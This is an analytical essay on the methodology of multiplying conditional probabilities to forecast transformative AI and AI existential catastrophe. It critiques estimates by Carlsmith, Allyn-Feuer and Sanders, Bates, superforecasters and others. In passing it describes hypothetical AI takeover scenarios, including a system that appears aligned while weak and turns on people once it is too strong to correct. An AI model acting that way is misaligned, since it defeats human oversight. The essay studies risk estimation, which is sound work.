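If adding premises lowers the answer, the effect should be clearest in a long list. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, multiplies ten probabilities. It estimates the chance that AI will transform the economy by 2043, with or without a catastrophe. To count, AI systems would have to be able to do almost any valuable job for about what a person costs, which the paper puts at $25 an hour, and be in wide use by that year.

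The table summarizes their steps. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded. They also filled in the list for 2100 to check the method.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find good enough algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI systems learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| An hour of human-level work costs under $25 to run | 16% | 75% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% | 90% |
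| Output of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| Caution due to AI itself doesn't | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| An economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The contest's judges had put the probability between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit 0.4% is also well below what they would have guessed before doing the calculation. They kept the product anyway, partly because they believed they had leaned towards optimism about AI when choosing the separate numbers.

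They expected the multiple-stage charge and discuss Silver's forecast in their essay. They answer partly that the steps are general enough to cover any realistic path. They also say they took the conditioning seriously. Assuming that the earlier steps succeed made their 46% for chips and electricity much higher, and they made war and regulation more likely because they expected rapid progress in AI to provoke both. Their 41% for 2100 is meant to show that the list doesn't force a low answer.

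The calculation for 2100 is a fair reply to one version of the charge. Seven of its nine numbers are 90% or higher, so the authors are willing to write high probabilities. It is weaker support for the 2043 figures, because somebody may be comfortable with 95% when there are decades to spare and still shade their estimates towards 50% when the deadline is close. The ten numbers for 2043 have a geometric mean of 58%, similar to the 61% of Carlsmith's six. The authors explained in the discussion of their essay that the small product comes from their uncertainty about each component. This is nearly what Soares objects to, since being unsure of ten things separately has made them almost certain about the whole.

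Readers raised several objections under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about the essay. One said that multiplying requires independence, but conditional probabilities can be multiplied without it, as the authors' 46% illustrates. Another disputed the estimate for war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would cause too long a delay at 75%, giving 30%. Most of this comes from the danger that China invades Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The reader pointed out that by the fifth step the world is already supposed to have hugely expanded chip production, so Taiwan would probably matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and said they may have been thinking too much of today's factories.

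Correcting the war step from 70% to 90% raises the total only from 0.40% to 0.51%. The same reader found a much larger effect by asking what could still bring about the outcome after a step had seemed to fail. He suggested a race between countries, scientific breakthroughs from an AI that is brilliant but expensive to run, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance, the total is about 14%, and even at 1% each it is about 3%.

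Allyn-Feuer and Sanders granted that they had given no explicit probability to such cases and that it would be reasonable to do so. The reader had chosen the percentages only for illustration, and he conceded that worlds missing the first five steps may miss them by decades. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put 99% of the probability in worlds where one of those steps fails, so even a small chance of success there can add much more than the original 0.4%. Excluded routes therefore matter much more here than for Carlsmith's list.

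A comment under *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that the paper's case is "very unnecessarily conjunctive", because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, very efficient software could make up for expensive chips. The commenter compared this to adding five numbers, each drawn from its own bell curve. The sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but someone who estimates that chance by requiring all five numbers to be above average gets 1 in 32, about 3%.

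The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, but that doesn't answer the comparison. The five draws are independent, so their conditional probabilities really are 50% each, and 1 in 32 is the correct probability of getting all five. The mistake is treating all five as necessary. After rereading the essay, however, the commenter withdrew part of the criticism because the step about cost does allow for software far more efficient than the brain. The authors calculated that step by combining ranges of possible software needs and possible hardware, which is a sensible way to let one offset the other. The objection is stronger against the separate step for learning speed, which the authors agreed would be no obstacle if good enough algorithms already existed in 2023.

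As of October 2026, none of these forecasts has reached its deadline, and no AI system can do nearly every human job. Progress in programming and mathematics since 2023 is a reason to put the first step above 60%. It is weaker evidence about the second and fourth steps, which depend more on physical work. If the paper's other estimates stay the same, certainty about the first step would raise the total only to 0.7%, certainty about the first two would raise it to 1.7%, and certainty about the first three would raise it to about 10%.

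So the 16% for running costs lowers the answer more than any other estimate on the list. It depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, which could be far too high or far too low. The commenter objected that the same reasoning implies matching human vision should take millions of times more computing power than anyone has used, yet machines already match people on a range of visual tasks. The authors denied assuming that a computer must imitate neurons precisely, and they gave substantial probability to software that needs much less computation than a brain. A reader persuaded by the vision example has a reason, unrelated to the number of steps, to reject the 0.4% answer.

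### Merging, re-splitting and estimating directly

An estimator can check her own list of premises by writing down a direct estimate of the overall probability before she gives any premise a number. If she waits until afterwards, she will remember the product and may adjust her estimate to fit. Suppose she writes 20%, and her premises are the same as Carlsmith's and multiply to 5%.

She should next merge neighbouring premises and estimate each merged claim from scratch. With Carlsmith's list, she might merge the third, fourth and fifth premises and ask how likely it is, once strong incentives exist, that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and go on to disempower humanity. His probabilities for these premises multiply to 10.4%. If her own estimate is closer to 30%, those three account for most of the gap between 5% and 20%, and she can leave the first two premises alone.

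The same check on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list would merge the last five steps. Together they imply a 62% chance that something stops the change in a world otherwise on course for it. A reader may accept 10% for pandemics and 30% for war and still find 62% too high for the group. That disagreement identifies a specific claim to argue about, though it doesn't prove the separate numbers wrong, since people forget possibilities when they judge a whole.

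The estimator can also re-split a premise in a new place and check whether the parts multiply back to her original number. For example, she might divide Carlsmith's fourth premise, which he rates at 65%, into the claim that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and the claim that the resulting damage exceeds a trillion dollars. If she gives these 90% and 85%, she gets 76.5% and has to decide whether she believes that or the 65%. If every new division lowers the answer and she rates each part at 80% or 90%, she is probably avoiding higher numbers. She can test this by considering how each part could be false. If she gave a part 90%, she should be able to say what would make it false one time in ten.

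She still has to explain the difference between her direct estimate and the product. To reach 20% by changing only the third, fourth and fifth premises, she would need them to average about 74%, whereas Carlsmith gives them 40%, 65% and 40%. If she goes through them and finds reason to go that high, the product was too low. If not, she may have been thinking of catastrophes that the premises exclude, in which case she should estimate those separately and add them. Or her direct guess may have skipped a necessary step, as one would expect from Bar-Hillel's result, and then she should lower the 20%.

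Averaging the two figures is a poor substitute for this. It would give her 12.5%, a total inconsistent with her own premises, and she wouldn't know which premise to change. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also had to choose between a product and a much higher intuitive estimate. Their explanation, that intuition underrates the combined effect of many requirements, is plausible in general. It would be more convincing if they had named the requirement their intuition had missed, and the step about cost is the obvious candidate.

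Agreement between the two estimates is less informative when one person makes both, since she can easily steer the second towards the first without noticing. It helps to have a colleague who hasn't seen the longer list work from the merged one.

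## Combining the numbers of several forecasters

An estimator who asks several colleagues to assign a probability to each of her premises has to combine their numbers. She could average the probabilities for each premise and multiply the averages, or she could multiply each colleague's probabilities and average the products. The two methods can give very different answers.

### The order of averaging and multiplying

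If one forecaster gives two premises 80% each and another gives them 20% each, the products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the forecasters' numbers first gives 50% for each premise, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%.

The difference is the covariance of the two sets of numbers. To calculate it, take the amount by which each forecaster's number for the first premise is above or below the group's average, multiply it by the corresponding amount for the second premise, and average the results. Here one forecaster is 30 points above average on both premises and the other is 30 points below on both, so the covariance is (0.3 × 0.3 + (−0.3) × (−0.3)) / 2 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. If a and b are the forecasters' numbers for two premises, then

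mean of (a × b) = (mean of a) × (mean of b) + covariance of a and b.

We can see why by writing each number as its group average plus a deviation. Multiplying out a × b then gives the product of the averages, two terms with one deviation each, and the product of the two deviations. Deviations sum to zero over the group, so the two middle terms disappear when we take the mean.

The covariance can also be negative. If one forecaster gives the two premises 80% and 20% and the other gives them 20% and 80%, each forecaster's product is 16%, while the product of the averages is still 25%. For a longer list, the estimator can apply the formula one premise at a time, using the product so far as a and the next premise as b.

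The right method depends on how she thinks her forecasters go wrong. If each has an even chance of being right about everything, her answer should be 34%, just as if a hidden common cause decided between the two sets of numbers. It should be 25% if learning who was right about the first premise would tell her nothing about who was right about the second. Christiano, Neyman and Xu write in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that multiplying averages is often quite successful as a default when nothing specific is known about a correlation. But an estimator who has each forecaster's complete list knows something about the correlation, because she can see whether the same people give high numbers throughout.

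Sometimes no forecaster has estimated every premise. If she asked engineers only about the first three premises and political scientists only about the next two, she would have no individual totals to average and would have to multiply the groups' answers.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities. Nine gave a number for every premise, Soares merged several premises, and two others each left one out. The table shows the nine complete sets and Carlsmith's own, with the overall probability each person stated. The reviewers include the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and several philosophers, among them Thorstad.

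| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
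| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Average | 62% | 69% | 51% | 58% | 52% | 85% | 10.6% | 12.7% |

Multiplying the six averages in the bottom row gives about 5.6%. Averaging the ten products gives 10.6%, nearly twice as much. The median product, halfway between Tarsney's and Carlsmith's, is about 4.3%.

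The gap between 5.6% and 10.6% arises late in the list of premises. After two premises, the product of the averages is 43% and the average of the products is 41%. After five, they are 6.6% and 11.3%. The fifth premise, that humanity is disempowered, contributes most to the gap. Its plain average is 52%, but weighting each person's answer by the probability they gave to the first four premises all being true raises the average to 71%, because people who think the first four likely also tend to think the fifth likely. Someone who trusted all ten forecasters equally at the start should use 71%, because the first four premises being true would be a reason to give Kokotajlo's and Lifland's numbers more weight.

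Kokotajlo and Lifland account for about 70% of the 10.6%. Without Kokotajlo the average product is 6.9%, and without either of them it is 4.0%. Someone who reports 10.6% as the reviewers' view is therefore relying mostly on the weight she gives to those two. This is reasonable if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Kokotajlo's numbers are right, because they should then add 4.4 percentage points to her estimate whatever the other nine believe. But she should choose the weights deliberately and treat equal weights for everyone who happened to review a report as only a starting point.

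The median avoids depending on two people, but it measures only what a reviewer in the middle of the group believes. It would stay at 4.3% even if Kokotajlo and Lifland both raised their totals to 99%.

Another puzzle in Kokotajlo's row is that his premises multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. The two can differ because the table's totals need not come from the premises. Routes to catastrophe that the premises exclude could in principle fill the gap, but they would have to be very dangerous. On his numbers, at least one premise fails in 56% of all cases, including the 23% of all cases in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If those 23% add nothing, a catastrophe would have to happen in almost two-thirds of the other 33% to bring the total up to 65%.

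Alternatively, Kokotajlo may not have fully believed the product of his own numbers. He raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry in his review, so he may have thought his separate numbers were too low. Anyone using his answers has to choose between his premises and his total. Using his total of 65% instead of the 44% product raises the group's average from 10.6% to 12.7%.

Requiring six separate numbers excluded Soares, who preferred fewer premises and gave the highest total, above 77%. It also excluded the two reviewers who skipped a premise, whose totals were 2% and less than 0.001%. Across all thirteen stated totals, counting Soares at 77%, the mean is about 16% and the median is 3.5%.

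### Agreement among people and dependence between events

One writer on LessWrong used the reviewers' numbers to argue that people underestimate how strongly the premises are correlated. He calculated a correlation coefficient for each pair of premises, which measures whether reviewers who rated one premise highly also tended to rate the other highly. The six premises make 15 pairs, 13 of which had positive coefficients. If a separate coin toss decided each sign, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

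He then warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. The coefficients aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of the pairs. Also, a low chance of seeing such data if there were no correlation is not the same as a low chance that there is no correlation. He also wondered whether he would have mentioned the result if it had gone the other way.

The writer's handling of Soares is another reason for caution. Soares had given 95% to merged groups of premises, and the writer split each figure equally among the premises in its group, giving each about 97% or 98%. Soares's row is therefore high almost everywhere, which pushes the coefficients up. With only the ten complete rows and plain percentages, 12 of the 15 coefficients are still positive, so the pattern doesn't depend on Soares. The strongest, about 0.9, links the third premise (the difficulty of alignment) with the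 fifth (disempowerment). The writer suggests this is because someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly will think alignment harder and a takeover easier.

But a correlation between forecasters' numbers is different from a correlation between the events they forecast. Ten commuters might all say there is a 20% chance that the bus will be late, and a 60% chance that the train will be late if the bus is. The covariance of their numbers is zero because they agree, even though they all believe that the delays are strongly connected. If one gambler thinks two coins both usually land heads, and another thinks both usually land tails, their numbers are perfectly correlated, but each may believe that the tosses are independent.

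The reviewers' numbers were also already conditional. Kokotajlo's 95% for the fifth premise assumes that the first four are true, so the high number may show that he conditioned well. Consistently high and low rows show that some reviewers are more worried about AI than others on every premise, but they can't show that any reviewer adjusted too little for the earlier premises, which was the writer's main claim.

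The pattern does matter to an estimator who is unsure whom to believe, and averaging the products takes account of it automatically.

### Mixing answers from different people

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates removed this covariance by design and reached a much lower estimate. The essay was an entry in a 2022 contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people who follow discussions of AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline, excluded catastrophes that someone deliberately ordered an AI to cause, and asked respondents to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been invented.

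Bates used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. A single run might therefore combine answers from six different people. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

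Bates attributes the low figure to an asymmetry in multiplication. If five premises are at 60% and one run draws 10% for the sixth, the product falls to 0.8%, and no high draw can fully make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. This explains why so many runs come out low, but it doesn't lower their average. Since the computer draws each answer independently, the covariance is zero on average, and the mean of the products must approach the product of the mean answers. The simulation's mean was about 9.7%, which can be found without a simulation by averaging each of the survey's six columns and multiplying the averages.

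The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. Calculating it means converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n forecasts, and converting the result back into a probability. Unlike an ordinary mean, which barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99%, this average treats them as far apart. Its supporters report that it beat the ordinary mean and the median in two large tests on forecasts with known outcomes, so it may well be a good way to combine several people's considered opinions.

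The geometric mean of odds is a poor way to combine the risks in different possible worlds. Bates interprets the runs as worlds we might live in, each with some chance of being ours. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6%. A simple bet shows the same problem. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, and a bet that pays four times your stake is fair. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%.

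The independent draws cause the other large problem. Suppose two forecasters have opposite views of AI, and one gives all six premises 10% while the other gives them all 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. A computer that draws each premise's answer at random from one of the two treats each forecaster as right about a random half of the premises. The most common kind of run takes three answers from each and gives about 0.1%, a total that neither forecaster would accept. The average over all the mixtures is 2.6%.

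When readers asked what happens if each survey respondent's answers stay together, Bates calculated that the respondents' own products average 17.3%, compared with 9.7% for the mixtures. Some missing answers make the comparison inexact, but the covariance seems to add about seven or eight percentage points. The geometric mean changes less, from 1.6% to 2.3%, and Bates regarded an error of that size as tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more.

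Extreme answers had an even larger effect on the headline estimate. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Similarly, for Carlsmith's reviewers, the geometric mean of odds of the ten products rises from 1.5% to about 5% if Thorstad is left out. Both geometric averages give extra influence to the least worried forecasters, unlike an ordinary average, which favors the most worried.

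The survey also asked for a direct estimate of the risk. The group's direct estimate was 23.2%, while its averages for the six premises multiplied to 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. These averages are geometric means of odds, which is why 18.7% is higher than the 9.7% from ordinary means. The gap could mean that splitting an outcome into premises lowers people's answers, but it could also appear if every respondent's premises multiplied exactly to their direct estimate, because multiplying a group's averages ignores the covariance. Testing for the bias requires comparing each person's product with their own direct estimate.

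Bates cared more about the spread of estimates than about the 1.6%, and the essay's argument about the spread is stronger. A homeowner who faces a 10% yearly risk of fire might buy insurance. If she learns that a bad electrician wired some houses on her street, so that her own risk is either 1% or 50%, she should first find out who wired her house. A fund deciding what research to support could similarly look for the facts that separate high estimates from low ones. One candidate from the survey is whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity. Self-described experts gave this premise 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, which was the only large difference between the two groups' answers.

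The spread in the simulation's results reflects differences of opinion among forecasters. Most runs combine opinions from different people into a set that no single person holds, so the fact that about half of the runs fell below 3% doesn't mean there is an even chance that we live in a low-risk world.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment's study of Carlsmith's premises makes it possible to compare the product of a group's forecasts for the premises with the group's forecast for the total. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract after the fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Superforecasters first reviewed Carlsmith's report separately. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. The results are the medians of those forecasts.

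| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

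The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's estimates. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 24.7%. Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics, and he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would still give a product of only 0.5% for all six premises, so most of the disagreement is about what AI systems would do and how people would respond.

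The superforecasters' stated total of 1% is five times the product of their medians, 0.2%. This gap could be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy but doesn't establish it, because the product of the medians can differ from the median total even when each forecaster's total equals the product of their own premise probabilities. Suppose three forecasters rate two premises at 90% and 10%, at 10% and 90%, and at 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. But two of the three forecasters have a total of 9%, so the median total is 9%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median total. For Carlsmith's ten complete rows, the medians multiply to 8.9%, about twice the median product of 4.3%.

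Good Judgment ended its survey by describing the multiple-stage fallacy as a bias towards low numbers and asking forecasters whether the product of their own numbers differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. This is the right comparison, but Good Judgment had told forecasters which direction to expect, and they answered only after working through the premises. Asking half of the forecasters for a direct estimate before they saw any premises would have avoided both problems.

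The superforecasters gave a higher figure on a separate question. Supposing that AGI arrives by 2070, their median chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 was 6%. This question allows 130 more years than the one behind the 1%, and it isn't restricted to catastrophes that satisfy all six premises. It also assumes AGI by 2070, which they thought 40% likely. Multiplying the two medians gives 2.4%, which is closer to the 1%. The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to explain a gap that large.

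Small decisions about the data can also move such medians. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because the term "strategic awareness" could be read in two ways, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets after noticing that counting both distorted the medians of the original, separate reviews. Another forecaster's entries were 0.01% on several questions where the written review supported a looser answer, such as "less than 0.5%".

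Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. But he accepted that he couldn't ignore their estimates altogether. If higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried, and the change should be larger if he had expected the superforecasters to agree with him. He thinks he would have expected their numbers to be lower than his, which is a reason for a small change.

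An estimator who hasn't taken a side can treat the superforecasters as one more forecaster. Her estimate is 3% if she weights their stated 1% and Carlsmith's 5% equally, and 2% if she gives theirs three times the weight of his. To go below 1%, she needs a reason to trust the product of their medians over the total they stated.

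## Testing the estimate against a chain for survival

An estimator who has multiplied premises for catastrophe can also list the conditions for survival, give each a probability, multiply them, and check whether the two totals are compatible. Soares proposes this test in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He suspects that Carlsmith's total is low mainly because it comes from a chain for catastrophe rather than one for survival.

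### Three conditions for survival

As an illustration, Soares supposes that humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone who wants to sound suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these aren't his numbers. But none of them looks rash, and the same person might accept Carlsmith's numbers for the six premises without noticing that the first set implies a risk of 77.5% and the second a risk of 5%.

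Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that the answer depends mostly on the claim that survival requires all three conditions, which clearly isn't certain. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

His reply greatly affects the total. The table keeps Soares's three numbers, treats the conditions as independent, and changes only how many of them survival requires.

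| Survival requires | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| all three conditions | 22.5% |
| any two | 67.5% |
| any one | 95% |

The last figure happens to equal Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on all three probabilities and still have risk estimates as far apart as 5% and 77.5%.

Carlsmith wasn't sure what it would mean to give a probability to "you need all three", since this is partly a claim about what his other probabilities ought to be. An estimator can avoid this problem by asking how likely survival is when at least one condition fails. If survival is certain when all three hold, Carlsmith's 95% estimate implies about a 94% chance of survival in the other 77.5% of futures. That is less optimistic than it sounds, because many of those futures contain no dangerous AI at all. If nobody can build APS systems by 2070, it doesn't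 matter whether alignment is easy or the research culture is competent. Carlsmith puts the chance that nobody can build them by then at 35%, and even Soares puts it at 15%.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) later set out a survival chain that he does believe. For things to go well, the world needs a way to deploy AGI that prevents global destruction, a solution to the technical alignment problem, and organizations that function well enough internally to handle the deployment safely. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. If the three conditions are necessary and together sufficient for survival, their probabilities must multiply to less than 10%, which means a geometric mean below about 46%.

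Soares was suspicious of Carlsmith's 5% because it was close to what middling probabilities would produce. A critic could say the same about Soares's 90%, since three conditions for survival at 50% each give an 87.5% chance of ruin. In both cases the resemblance is weak evidence, and a better test of Soares's estimate is whether the three conditions are as unlikely and as necessary as he assumes.

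### Why negating the premises isn't enough

Carlsmith's report already contains a version of his argument about things going well, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares didn't accept it as a test. De Morgan's law, a basic rule of logic, explains why:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

If the premises are not all true, at least one is false. A conjunctive account of catastrophe, in which every premise must hold, is therefore also a disjunctive account of survival, in which only one premise needs to fail. If an estimator gives each of six premises a probability of 50%, multiplying them gives a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe, and the negated version gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival, or 98.4%. The two results must agree because the chance of survival is 100% minus the chance of catastrophe.

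Carlsmith replied that he had written the positive version mainly to address a different bias. Some people think scepticism is a virtue, so they give low probabilities to claims of any kind. Asking for the probability of a premise and of its negation can expose this bias, but not a tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Suppose a premise is really 90% likely. A habitual sceptic might give it 80% and its negation 5%, which add up to only 85%. Someone drawn towards 50% might say 70% and 30%, which add up to 100% although both are 20 points off.

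The conditions in a real survival chain have to come from thinking about how humanity would survive. Soares's "20 years to prepare", for example, isn't the denial of any of Carlsmith's premises, so an estimator has to think again before giving it a probability.

### Many ways to fail

Survival chains have their own characteristic error, because a long list of ways an outcome could happen can make it look nearly certain. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed calling this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which the estimator slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and then adds them up. The writer had rarely seen anyone do the calculation explicitly. More often, people say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

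The routes may also overlap. Suppose an estimator lists ten ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 100%, which would be right only if no two could happen in the same future. Treating them as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. But suppose all ten depend on some AI system becoming able to overcome human defences, which has a 20% chance, and each route then has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, yet the chance that at least one happens is

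20% × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 20%.

The estimator who assumed independence arrived at a risk more than three times the correct figure. An eleventh route of the same kind would barely change the correct figure, but it would raise hers to 69%.

This is the original fallacy applied to survival. By De Morgan's law, humanity survives only if it avoids the first route to catastrophe, and the second, and so on. Someone who multiplies ten unconditional 90% chances of avoiding them gets 35% instead of 80%. The error lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome the estimator writes as a chain.

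### Getting everything right at the first attempt

The LessWrong dialogue about two dozen changes makes this charge against pessimists. Its pessimist argues that developers get only one critical attempt, because an AI system can seem aligned while it is weak and turn on people once it is too strong for them to correct.

The optimist answers that engineers build machines on land that then work in aeroplanes and submarines. The pessimist asks whether they would also work inside the sun. The optimist also points to programs that generate pictures, which succeeded because a training method that works for birds tends to work for hands as well. Before these programs existed, a sceptic could have argued that one would have to get hands, birds, pleasing colours and hundreds of other things right, and that these were too many separate problems for anyone to solve.

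Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a training method generalizes well. If it does, each of 24 problems has a 99.5% chance of being solved; if it doesn't, each has an 80% chance. Each problem then has a 91.7% chance overall, and treating the problems as independent gives a 12.5% chance of solving all 24. Calculating the two cases separately and weighting them by their probabilities gives 53%, nearly all of it from the case in which the method generalizes well.

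Readers made two good replies. One was that nobody solved image generation at the first attempt. The early programs were terrible, and developers were able to improve them gradually because a bad picture hurts no one. This doesn't refute the optimist's point about correlation, but it weakens her example as evidence that the common cause of success would be there when developers can't try again.

Another reader questioned whether the critical attempt must ever come. If people keep getting better at controlling AI systems, a system that would be lethal today might be harmless by the time somebody builds it. The reader thought control that good was as doubtful as alignment unless development paused. But people could survive this way without all 24 solutions, so the pessimist's chain leaves out possible routes, just as Carlsmith's does.

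The optimist ends by asking for a version of the argument that doesn't need two dozen independent failures, and the pessimist doesn't supply one. The pessimist could have argued for a single cause of failure, such as AI systems behaving well in tests only because they are too weak to gain from behaving badly. If so, success in every test is poor evidence of what they will do later, however many problems the developers have solved. An estimator can give this claim about how training works one probability instead of 24.

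### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the risk by considering four ways humanity might avoid destruction. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. In alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

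Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone and the next toss happens only after a tail. Each probability is therefore conditional on the earlier failures:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(ban fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no technical plateau and the ban fails) × P(oversight fails | the other three have failed).

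The table shows the result calculated for several imaginary forecasters. Its four middle columns give the chance that each way of surviving succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
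| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For a forecaster who gives each way of surviving a 5% to 25% chance, the paper reports a risk of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. The paper also says that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

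Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%, which they consider a strong attitude. It is less strong than it sounds, because the moderate optimist's 50% for alignment, and 50% for oversight if alignment fails, already give a 75% chance that one of them works.

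Although the list is about survival, it isn't the survival chain that Soares asked for. Any one of the four is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. Middling probabilities therefore push the risk down, as in Carlsmith's list. Adding a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance of success, would halve the moderate optimist's risk estimate of 6.25%.

Leaving out a way to survive, however, can make the estimate too high, whereas leaving a route to catastrophe out of Carlsmith's list can make it too low. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that if humanity could survive in a way that isn't on the list, it might do so even if all four listed ways failed, so the product is an upper bound on the risk. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned and beyond anyone's control, in which none can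 take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that the label doesn't matter if nobody thought of the scenario when choosing the number for oversight.

An estimator could add a fifth item for every other way of surviving, but she would have little idea what number to give it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how arbitrary the result would be. At 50%, the extra item lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If she then splits that item into four separate possibilities at 50% each, the risk falls to 0.4%.

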